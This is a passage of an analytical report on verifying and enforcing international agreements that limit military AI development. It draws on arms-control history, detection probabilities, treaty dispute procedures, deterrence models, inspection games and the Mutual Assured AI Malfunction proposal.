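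The Soviet rate may be too pessimistic for AI. Biopreparat's staff could rarely travel, many knew only their own part of the work, and nobody had offered them a safe way to report it. AI researchers may have worked abroad and have former colleagues in the inspecting country, although vetted military staff would still be less likely to talk.

Informants can also be mistaken, hold a grudge or want a reward. Allied inspectors faced this problem when they paid for information in Germany after 1918. An informant's report is most useful when it contains something that others can check, such as an address or a serial number.

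### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies found the 9M729 missile and North Korea's enrichment work when inspectors had not. They would have less to intercept from a large training run than its size suggests, because most of the traffic passes between chips inside the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the traffic entering or leaving the building is modest and intermittent, and could easily belong to some other business.

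Other sensors can pick up the vibration and noise of fans and compressors, or the electromagnetic emissions of the computers. These could be especially useful at underground sites, which satellites cannot see into. But many kinds of factory also vibrate and make noise, so those signals alone may not identify a data centre. The sensors also have to be near the site, which makes them better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

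Challenge inspections are another way to follow up a suspicion. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could ask to inspect a particular place or choose places at random. Random visits would rarely find an undeclared programme in a large country, so the value of these inspections depends on reliable information about where to look.

Inspectors would also have less to find than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA can detect traces of uranium years after someone has moved the material, whereas a calculation leaves no residue. Heavy cabling and oversized cooling would suggest that a building once held many computers, but not what they did. Inspectors would need to arrive while the chips were still there. That may be hard to arrange at a military base, as North Korea's refusal of an IAEA inspection in 1993 suggests.

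### Following chips or finding buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips first and looking for secret data centres second. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while a secret data centre may be hard to detect. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement restricts, and several data centres can work together as one.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. They consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. New advanced chips would therefore come from known factories, and a state with its own chipmakers would have to let foreigners check their output.

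Tracing still leaves a gap between knowing who owns a chip and knowing where it is, as Epoch AI's figures of 78 and 15 per cent illustrate. Searching for buildings can narrow that gap, because imagery limits how many hidden chips can be in one place, while tracing limits their total number. Suppose 300,000 chips are missing and any site above 10 megawatts would stand out. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips would have to be spread across at least 45 sites, each with deliveries, a power supply and staff who might talk.

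The 10-megawatt figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It rests mainly on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is doing so, nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

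### What a search for compute can miss

Distributed training splits one run among several sites, so no single building has to be large enough to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips that might be combined. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor facilities that look too small to matter.

MIRI argues that hiding chips in small groups would be very hard on the scale needed for the largest models. To stay below its draft's registration limit of 16 H100s, a violator would need tens of thousands of separate groups, and technicians would have to visit each one. A technician might report the violation, and inspectors who found one group might discover its connection to the others. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the low registration limit. If the limit were 1,000 chips, a violator would need far fewer sites and technicians. The risk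 of a report also depends on whether a technician who services a few servers has any reason to think they are illegal.

None of the physical methods can find a copied file of model weights, and a state that has one does not need a large data centre to use the model. Only an informant, an intelligence source or the model's use in a visible operation is likely to reveal the copy.

A search for compute will miss almost all small military models, because one workstation may be enough to train them. If an agreement restricts autonomous drones, verifiers have to look for signs of the drones, such as test flights, production lines, purchases of motors and cameras, and units training with drones.

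### Combining the chances

Several weak detection methods can be stronger together. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a state trying to hide a programme is caught if it fails even once. So the state has to evade every method in every year.

Suppose that chip tracing has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden programme in any year, satellites have a 15 per cent chance and whistleblowers a 10 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones. If the three methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss the programme for a year is

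0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.612

so the chance of finding it is about 39 per cent. Over three years it is 1 − 0.612³, or about 77 per cent.

If the breakout time is one year, only the first figure matters. The violator has a 61 per cent chance of gaining its capability before anyone notices. If other states need three months to react, they must find the programme within nine months, and they have a 31 per cent chance of doing so.

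Breakout time depends heavily on what the violator already has. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan, build and start up. If a training run takes another three months, a state that starts from nothing needs 21 to 33 months, and at the same rates the chance of discovery is 58 to 74 per cent. A state that already has the chips installed and running needs only the three months, and the chance is 12 per cent. Satellites are also most useful during construction, because an operating data centre changes little from month to month. The best opportunity to find a programme may therefore have passed before the forbidden training begins.

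Breakout time can also shrink while everybody complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in developing the most advanced AI, during which two countries keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have much more compute. With the three illustrative methods, the chance of discovery before it caught up would fall from 39 to 21 per cent. In this example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The inputs are hypothetical and do not estimate either country's capabilities, but the effect would occur in any pause that let computing capacity grow.

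As with the layers of checks at declared sites, the combined figures are too high if the methods tend to fail together. Suppose that half of all hidden programmes are guarded too well for any of the three methods to find, and that each method has twice its usual chance of finding the rest. The methods' average yearly chances of detection are still 20, 15 and 10 per cent.

| Relationship between the methods | Found within one year | Found within three years |
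|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | 77% |
| All three fail against the best-guarded half | 33% | 48% |
| Satellites and whistleblowers find only what chip tracing finds anyway | 20% | 49% |

In the middle row, more years of searching barely raise the chance of detection, because it can never exceed 50 per cent. A government that treated each year's search as independent would be far too confident, after three years without a detection, that no undeclared programme existed.

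Methods can also support one another, as the IAEA's samples and American satellite images did in North Korea. An analyst can use an engineer's tip to decide which of a thousand buildings to examine, and a photograph of unexplained cooling equipment can justify a challenge inspection. This requires governments to share what they know, but they often prefer to protect their sources, as the United States did when it withheld its evidence on the 9M729 missile.

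## Judging a suspected violation

Most signals from a search will have innocent explanations, because most buildings and purchases are innocent. Suppose analysts list 500 buildings with unusually heavy cooling for their size, and 10 of them hold undeclared AI clusters. A test based on heat images catches 90 per cent of the real clusters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other buildings. On average it raises

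10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms  and  490 × 0.05 = 24.5 false ones

so only about 27 per cent of the alarms are real. The test gives the right answer for 95 per cent of the buildings, but there are so many innocent ones that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose the analysts then apply a second, equally accurate test to the flagged buildings. It would again flag 8.1 of the 9 real clusters but only 1.2 of the false alarms. About 87 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real, though the analysts would miss nearly two clusters instead of one.

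| Rule for raising an alarm | Real clusters found, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9 | 24.5 | 27% |
| Both tests must flag the building | 8.1 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Either test may flag it | 9.9 | 47.8 | 17% |
| Both must flag it, but half of the first test's false alarms always fool the second | 8.1 | 12.9 | 39% |

The 87 per cent figure holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A frozen-food warehouse could look suspicious both in heat images and in electricity records, because its refrigeration runs day and night. Records of chip purchases would be a better second test, since food companies rarely buy AI chips in bulk.

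The result also depends on how common cheating is. If only one of the 500 buildings held a cluster, a building that failed both independent tests would still have a 61 per cent chance of not holding one.

A government can reasonably ask another government in private about a suspected violation when the suspicion has a one-in-four chance of being right, but it needs much better evidence before it makes a public accusation.

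### From private query to political decision

Two treaties set out the steps between a suspicion and a finding: the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and the nuclear test ban, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Each has an Executive Council, a committee of member states that handles disputes.

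| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | If the suspected state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Any member may ask; the other has 10 days to explain | 48 hours to explain | The asking state can go to the Council |
| Request through the Council | The Council passes it on within a day; 10 days to answer; experts may then examine the data | The Council passes it on within a day; 48 hours to answer | The Council can hold a special meeting; after 60 days, a member can ask for a session of all members of the chemical convention |
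| Inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours | Needs 30 Council votes within 96 hours | The refusal breaks the treaty, but inspectors cannot force their way in |
| Technical assessment | Inspectors report the facts and how much access they had | The same; the host has 48 hours to comment on a draft | The report records the restrictions |
| Political decision | The Council considers whether a breach occurred and can recommend action to all members | The Council considers whether a breach occurred and can take or recommend action | The case can go to the United Nations |

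A state can skip the questions and request an inspection at once. To discourage abuse, both treaties let their Councils consider charging a state for an inspection if its request was baseless. The test-ban Council could also suspend that state's right to request more inspections.

The treaties differ on what evidence can support a request. The test-ban treaty accepts data from its own monitoring stations and technical information from a state's satellites or sensors. An engineer's tip would apparently not be enough by itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for "all appropriate information" behind the concern. This is a better model for AI, where an insider may provide the best evidence.

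An agreement on military AI would need shorter deadlines than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a calculation leaves no residue. Under the convention's deadlines, a state hiding 10,000 H100s could take 22 days to answer both rounds of questions. In that time, the chips could complete seven training runs of 10²⁴ operations each at 40 per cent of top speed.

The suspected state would also have time to prepare for an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, it would hear of the request within six hours, while the team could take six days to arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, but it gives the host up to 108 hours after the arrival to let the team into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, which might stop anyone removing chips by lorry but would not stop anyone deleting files. An AI agreement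 could therefore require a state to preserve its computer logs from the moment it receives a query.

### Error, ambiguity, technical breach and cheating

The suspected state's explanation matters because the same evidence can point to very different conduct. Under an agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations and requires notice of chip transfers, for example, inspectors might come across:

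- An error: a clerk leaves a late delivery of ten servers off the register.
- An ambiguity: a laboratory trains two models with 7 × 10²³ operations each and merges them. The text does not settle whether this was one run above the cap or two below it.
- A technical breach: a company moves chips between declared sites and gives notice a week late. It has broken a clear rule but gained nothing of military value.
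- Deliberate cheating: an operator disguises a forbidden training run as weather forecasting and falsifies the logs.

The INF Treaty produced several of these. The Soviet Union corrected errors in its first data declaration in 1988, according to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. It also broke a rule on transporting missiles, but had notified the United States of nearly 200 such journeys. It changed its practice after the two sides discussed the matter.

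The case of the SS-23 missiles was less clear. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 of these Soviet-made missiles, although the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate all of "its" SS-23s. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that the United States shared with West Germany. The United States eventually concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably" violated the rules on destroying warheads. A party can therefore also use an ambiguity in a treaty to hide cheating.

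A state's response to a query may help distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate concealment. An honest operator can produce the delivery note for the ten servers and correct the register. If an operator's later registers also contain errors, and every error understates the number of chips, an innocent explanation becomes harder to believe.

Evidence that a state could break an agreement does not show that it has. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control official, points out in *Witness for the Prosecution* that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons. He also notes that the test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, which are not even grounds for an inspection. The same rule in an AI agreement would let a state assemble everything it needed for a forbidden training run, which could then take only days. Drafters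 could avoid this by making an unregistered cluster a breach in itself, as the MIRI draft does.

### Who decides

Inspectors usually let others decide whether a state has broken an agreement, as they did under the INF Treaty. Ifft explains that in the main American-Soviet agreements this made inspections less confrontational, and allowed for the possibility that a judgement might need intelligence the inspectors had not seen. Each government can then decide for itself, or the decision can fall to a joint commission or an international body.

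The United States publishes its judgements of arms-control compliance every year. The State Department drafts the report using evidence from intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence has to agree to it (U.S. State Department, 2024). The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers American compliance as well as that of other countries. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) called the United States the only country that formally assessed others in this way. Many smaller states lack the satellites and analysts to do the same.

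A national government can judge a suspected violation without anyone's permission, but it can also be wrong. In 1987 American agencies disagreed about whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded a 150-kiloton treaty limit. They estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves, which lose less energy in the rock under the Soviet test site than under Nevada. Analysts who corrected too little for this difference would overestimate the size of the Soviet explosions.

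Three agencies thought a violation was probable and three did not. President Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet test from close range, and the result supported a larger correction. The result was persuasive because the measurement did not depend on the disputed correction. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the accusation in 1990. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on nuclear testing in 1987, believes politics influenced the original decision.

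A joint commission lets rivals discuss such evidence before either makes an accusation. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) describes New START's commission. The commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and its discussions were confidential. It could settle compliance questions and make technical changes to the treaty's protocol, but could not alter either side's main obligations.

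Each side in effect had a veto, which it could also use by not attending. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, Russia postponed a November 2022 meeting about inspections the day before it was due to start. The treaty required a meeting within 45 days of the date requested, but Russia refused to reschedule. The United States treated the missed deadline as a violation in itself. A missed deadline was much easier to prove than a hidden warhead, but treating it as a violation did not get the commission to meet again.

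International bodies have more members, so one state's absence does not stop them, but their powers vary. The International Peace Institute (2017) noted that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who was responsible. Members later gave that task to other staff.

Voting rules can decide whether a suspicion gets any further.

| Body | Members | Decision | Votes needed | What blocks the decision |
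|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START commission (treaty expired) | 2 | Settling a compliance question | Both | Either member |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Stopping a challenge inspection | 31 | 11 members not voting to stop it |
| Test-ban Executive Council (treaty not in force) | 51 | Approving an inspection | 30 | 22 members not voting for it |
| IAEA Board | 35 | Finding a breach of safeguards | Majority of those voting | No single member |
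| UN Security Council | 15 | Ordering binding measures | 9, with no permanent member against | Any of the 5 permanent members |

If half of a treaty's Executive Council abstains, an inspection goes ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but fails under the test-ban treaty. The Convention's rule seems better for an AI agreement, because many governments would hesitate to vote against either the United States or China. Referring either country, or Russia, to the Security Council would probably achieve little, because all three have vetoes.

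A joint commission can discuss classified evidence and let a state correct a mistake quietly, but if the dispute leaks, both governments may find it harder to back down. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War, media uproar sometimes pushed governments into announcing conclusions before they had analysed the data properly. Intelligence agencies withhold evidence from an international body because they fear that leaks would expose their sources. Ifft suggests that states use secret information to direct inspectors to a site without revealing how they got the information. Inspectors would learn over time which states gave reliable tips.

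He also argues that most of the world finds an international body's conclusions more credible than any single country's, particularly after the United States and its allies failed to find the weapons they had expected in Iraq. But such a body can report a violation more confidently than it can report compliance, since inspectors may have missed the relevant site.

Demanding equally strong proof for every kind of limit would be unrealistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Governments that insisted on near-certainty would hardly ever find a violation involving these weapons. They could instead state how confident they are, as American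 reports did with "likely" and "probable", though the test-ban case shows that cautious wording does not prevent a false accusation.

### How serious a breach must be

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the Senate a test of effective verification during its hearings on the INF Treaty. Under his test, the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Verification can therefore be effective even if it misses small breaches. In terms of breakout time, the test requires that

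time to detect + time to judge + time to respond < breakout time

In the earlier case, breakout takes one year and a response takes three months. If other states detect the programme after six months, they have less than three months to agree on what they have found. A process with the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines might finish in that time, but political agreement often takes far longer. NATO endorsed the American finding on the 9M729 missile five years after Washington first raised the issue with Moscow.

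During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that violations could matter even if they brought little advantage. It also argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them. A state that gets away with a small breach may also try a larger one. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's test to the Senate but added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations.

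Ifft observes that a policy of treating every breach as serious would catch many countries, including the United States, because late reports and incomplete data are so common. Hafemeister found that none of the six definite Soviet violations of the INF Treaty listed in a 1993 American report was militarily significant. The report gave about 20 times as much space to violations as to compliance, although the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles it declared. An opponent of an agreement can always demand a stricter standard. According to the foreword to a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass, disputes about verification often conceal disagreement over whether arms control is desirable at all.

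Baker's version seems the most workable for AI, because it lets inspectors record a late notice without treating it as a crisis, and take it more seriously if it keeps happening. But software makes military significance hard to judge. A single drone with a forbidden autonomous mode poses little threat to a large army, but if the same state owns 5,000 compatible drones, it might copy the software to all of them overnight, before inspectors could arrive even on 12 hours' notice. Verification would then fail Nitze's test unless other states treated the first drone as a significant violation, or the agreement also limited how many drones the state could own.

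## Responding to violations and deterring them

The prospect of detection deters cheating only if the cheater expects to suffer for it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that a government will risk detection if it expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose if caught. He developed the argument in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

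Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé expected the injured government to hesitate even when its evidence was good, because it might not want to endanger long-term policies that seemed more important than a violation it could no longer prevent. Iklé thought world opinion would help little because the public soon forgets. He expected economic and political sanctions to worry a cautious violator more than a reckless one, and thought they were unlikely to work without military measures.

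Iklé divided those military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have held without the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests. A state that expects only this response has nothing to lose by cheating, since it gains an advantage if it goes undetected and is no worse off if it is caught. Punitive measures, such as a large increase in defence spending, could leave the cheater worse off than before. They also hurt the state that takes them, which has to pay for the weapons and risk a faster arms race.

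Events later that year showed how slow even a restorative response can be. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of atmospheric tests with only two days' notice. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. No treaty was in force and detection was immediate, so the delay came entirely from the response.

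When an agreement has many members, some may also hesitate to respond to a violation because it does not threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations for this reason, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. An undeclared computing cluster in China or the United States might likewise alarm the other country but few others.

Governments sometimes hide violations they have detected. According to *Spotlights Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified documents, American leaders obscured breaches of the nuclear rules when they believed that a state's progress was irreversible and that publicity would lead other states to break the rules too. The owner of a finished AI model can copy it, so progress might well look irreversible at that point, and a government that discovered the model could also be tempted to hide the violation.

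### Whether violators need help or punishment

Iklé had deliberate cheats in mind, but Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that these are rare. They say states more often breach a treaty because it is ambiguous, or because they lack the means to comply or need more time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the restricted chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help.

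Proponents of what Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls the managerial school compare compliance to a motorway speed limit, where the police tolerate slight speeding and concentrate on keeping it within acceptable bounds. Security treaties should allow less leeway because the stakes are higher, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. They argue that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value, so governments should rely mainly on persuasion, technical assistance and better ways to settle disputes.

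In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with treaties, but think this may be because most treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They call an agreement "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

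The main illustration is a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the agreed cut gets larger. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if cheating leads to two periods without co-operation. Even the threat of ending co-operation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain by cheating, but the punishment does not have to resemble the offence.

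The record of arms control gives this argument some support. The SALT agreements of the 1970s had little enforcement and required little. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more, and Downs and colleagues report that all its parties broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their 33,000-ton limit, but the US Navy claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight. This is the kind of ambiguity the Chayeses describe.

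The INF Treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because the Soviet Union carried out deep cuts without facing special penalties for cheating. They reply that such treaties may look deeper than they were, because the political system that made the weapons no longer exists. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty four years before its own collapse. A government that has decided it no longer wants a weapon may need little enforcement, even when the cut is large.

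The two views mostly apply to different kinds of breach. If a small country fails to register its computing clusters because it does not know what its companies own, sending a team of technicians will achieve more than imposing sanctions. A duty to notify others of large exercises is shallow enough that persuasion can sustain it. A cap on training compute is a deep restriction for a state that expects a military advantage from larger models, so it would probably need serious penalties.

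Patience is also risky when a state is testing the limits. Before the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union built others up to 400 kilometres from its borders, arguably too far inland for the ABM Treaty, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the lack of reaction encouraged Moscow to build the Krasnoyarsk radar even further inland.

### How likely detection and response must be

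Iklé's argument can be put as a formula. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody punishes it, and *L* what it loses if others do, both compared with complying. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation in time, and *r* the chance that they then respond. The state can expect to gain

(1 − *pr*)*G* − *prL*

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means that

*pr* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

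Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 20. The chance of timely detection must then exceed one third if a response is certain, or two thirds if the chance of a response is one half. The table gives the required chance of detection for other penalties, with *G* still at 10.

| Loss if punished | Response certain | Response one time in two | Response one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
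| 20 | 33% | 67% | Cannot deter |
| 40 | 20% | 40% | 80% |

In the cells marked "cannot deter", a state would expect to gain from cheating even if detection were certain, so better satellites or more inspectors would not help. A harsher threat can be less effective if governments are less willing to carry it out. If doubling the penalty from 20 to 40 cuts the chance of a response from a half to a quarter, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 67 to 80 per cent. A purely restorative response makes *L* zero, so a state can expect to gain from cheating unless detection and response are both certain.

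In the earlier example of a search for a hidden programme, the chance of detecting it early enough to respond was 31 per cent. To deter a violation, the penalty would have to be more than about 2.2 times the gain if a response to detection were certain, and more than about 5.5 times if a response followed half the time.

Nobody can measure *G* or *L* for a real government, and the cheater acts on its own estimates. Soviet leaders, for example, expected others to see the Krasnoyarsk radar but thought the response would be mild. Koch and colleagues suggest that unequal stakes may matter most. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. Deterrence failed in all four cases, but Koch and colleagues concede that the sample may be skewed because they chose cases in which a state had cheated.

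The formula also treats detection and response as separate, although weak evidence makes a response less likely. If an intelligence agency is fairly sure that a hidden cluster exists but cannot show its evidence to allies, *p* may be high while *r* stays low. Some violations lose their value once discovered, which is why the Chayeses think openness can deter cheating even without sanctions. Openness works less well against a training run that finishes within days than against a radar that takes years to build.

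### Why inspections should be unpredictable

The chance of detection depends partly on timing. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) used game theory to work out how inspectors should spread a limited number of checks over a series of events, such as suspicious tremors under a test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* recasts the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Avenhaus and Zamir's *Inspection Games* (1995) surveys the field that grew out of these arms-control problems.

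In a small version, the agreement lasts two periods and the inspector can make one visit. The rival can violate the agreement once and knows whether the inspector has already visited. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the rival complies.

| | Rival cheats in the first period | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in the first period | +1 | −1, because the rival can then cheat safely |
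| Inspector saves the visit | −1 | 0, because the rival expects a visit and complies |

An inspector with a fixed plan always scores −1, because the rival cheats in the other period. The inspector should therefore choose the period at random. If the chance of a visit in the first period is *q*, the average score is 2*q* − 1 when the rival cheats at once and −*q* when it waits. Both scores equal −1/3 when *q* is one third, so the rival gains nothing by choosing one period over the other. A coin toss would be worse, because the rival would wait and the average score would be −1/2.

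The inspector does better to save the visit two times in three, because an unused visit still deters cheating, and once it is used the rival can cheat without being caught. Even with the penalties in the earlier example, where a cheater gains 10 if undetected and loses 20 if caught, the rival would expect to gain 2.5 against the inspector's best possible schedule.

Negotiators could avoid this by not fixing the number of visits. If the inspector tossed a coin in each of the two periods and visited on heads, the average would still be one visit, but the rival would face a 50 per cent chance of detection whenever it cheated. That is above the one-third chance needed to deter it when a response is certain. The rival would have to accept that inspectors might come twice, and the inspecting side would have to accept that there might be no visits at all. The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota,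 so a government that had received its last visit of the year knew it would face no more short-notice inspections until the following year.

### Choosing a response to cheating on AI

Research on verifying AI agreements offers little guidance on penalties. Scher and Thiergart, for example, exclude enforcement from their report. The comparison below therefore draws on older agreements and on what is known about chips and training.

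| Response | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restored access and extra inspections | Errors, unclear rules and blocked visits | A deliberate cheat loses little |
| Chip and cloud cut-offs | States that depend on foreign suppliers | Chips already installed keep working |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Cautious governments with a lot of foreign trade | Slow, and costly to the states that impose them |
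| Matching suspension | Limits that the cheater wants to preserve | May only restore the balance |
| Standing reserve capability | Violations with a short breakout time | Can look like preparation for cheating |
| Sabotage or attack | Large, fixed sites | Retaliation and the loss of inspections |

When the evidence is ambiguous, the obvious first step is to ask the suspected state to restore inspectors' access. The state might hand over its computer logs, admit an extra inspection team and let inspectors install permanent sensors. This improves the chance of detecting the next violation, but it would do little to deter a state that expected no harsher response.

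Closing a violator's cloud account takes only minutes, so it is the fastest way to stop one that rents its computing power abroad. Refusing to sell a violator more chips works slowly, because a state with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run within days, long before the lack of new chips mattered. Threatening to restrict sales also deters little cheating if they are already restricted, as US chip sales to China are now. An agreement could make the threat stronger by relaxing those controls and restoring them after a violation.

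Iran's nuclear deal included an automatic penalty. European governments used it to bring back UN sanctions in 2025, and Iran responded by abandoning its agreement on the inspectors' return. An automatic penalty may therefore be credible and still fail to restore compliance. The threat of one probably works better before a violation, when the government still has something to lose.

World trade law shows how rules can make a response more certain. Under the old system, either party to a dispute could veto a finding or a request to retaliate, and members authorised retaliation only once. From 1995 the new World Trade Organization authorised it unless every member objected, so the violator could no longer block it alone. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the period's deeper cuts to trade barriers without stronger enforcement. But the United States blocked the appointment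 of appeal judges, so since late 2019 a losing country has been able to stall a case by appealing to a body with no members.

Automatic penalties would suit breaches that are easy to prove, such as missing a deadline or refusing entry to inspectors. They would be dangerous if triggered by ambiguous evidence, such as a power reading that might indicate a training run, because states that had complied could be punished over false alarms.

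Matching suspension means the injured state stops observing the limit the other side has broken. The law of treaties allows this after a serious breach. The United States did something similar when it withheld its New START data. In an AI agreement, the injured state might resume large training runs, but it would start behind the violator, and both sides would lose the restraint they wanted. The threat of suspension is most useful against a government that benefits from the agreement and hopes to cheat without ending it.

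A standing reserve could shorten the delay. The injured state would keep chips, trained staff and tested plans ready, so that it could start a run within days instead of building a data centre first. Similarly, before the Senate approved the 1963 test ban, the Kennedy administration promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. But a reserve also shortens its owner's breakout time. Inspectors from both sides could seal the reserve chips, so that breaking the seals would serve as a warning.

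Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and choose their responses before signing an agreement. American officials had thought an illegal radar very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. Koch and colleagues also warn against announcing red lines a government is not prepared to enforce. A 2017 UN resolution on North Korea prepared for some violations by encouraging states to stop ships suspected of carrying banned cargo. An AI agreement could similarly specify who may search a shipment for smuggled chips.

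### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most drastic response is to destroy or disrupt the forbidden project. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move to open attacks on power supplies or data centres. If states expect this response, they have little reason to seek dominance.

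The best case for MAIM is that it does not depend on a treaty, a vote or a rival's goodwill. The largest training projects need huge buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide and easy to damage. Sabotage could both punish a cheater and deny it the gain, whereas sanctions leave it with the finished model. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make the threat safer by agreeing on how escalation would proceed and by building data centres away from cities. They also see a role for inspections, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show its rivals that it is not attempting what they fear.

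Critics doubt that states could identify a violation or the source of an attack with enough confidence. A large cluster may be training a commercial model, and an outsider may not know when a project has become dangerous. If the saboteur corrupts the training in secret, the victim may blame a software fault and not learn that cheating gets punished. If the victim suspects an attack, it may retaliate against the wrong country. Claiming responsibility would make the threat clearer but turn a deniable operation into an open attack.

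Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could lead to a war, because that state might respond as it would to any other attack on its territory. The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is misleading here, because a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas an AI project becomes threatening gradually. MAIM would also put leaders under pressure to strike while the evidence was still poor, since an attack is most useful before training ends. A threat limited to covert disruption would be less dangerous, but the other side could not be sure it would stay limited.

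Copies of a model's weights weaken the threat further. Engineers save the weights regularly during training in case equipment fails. Suppose an attack destroys the 2,000 chips training the earlier 70-billion-weight model two months into a three-month run. If the owner has a recent copy elsewhere and another 2,000 chips, it can finish the run in one more month. Once training is complete, the attacker would have to find and destroy every copy of the weights. Supporters can reply that the largest projects need far more chips, which the owner could not quickly replace. But this argument limits MAIM to those projects and leaves out the small models that guide drones.

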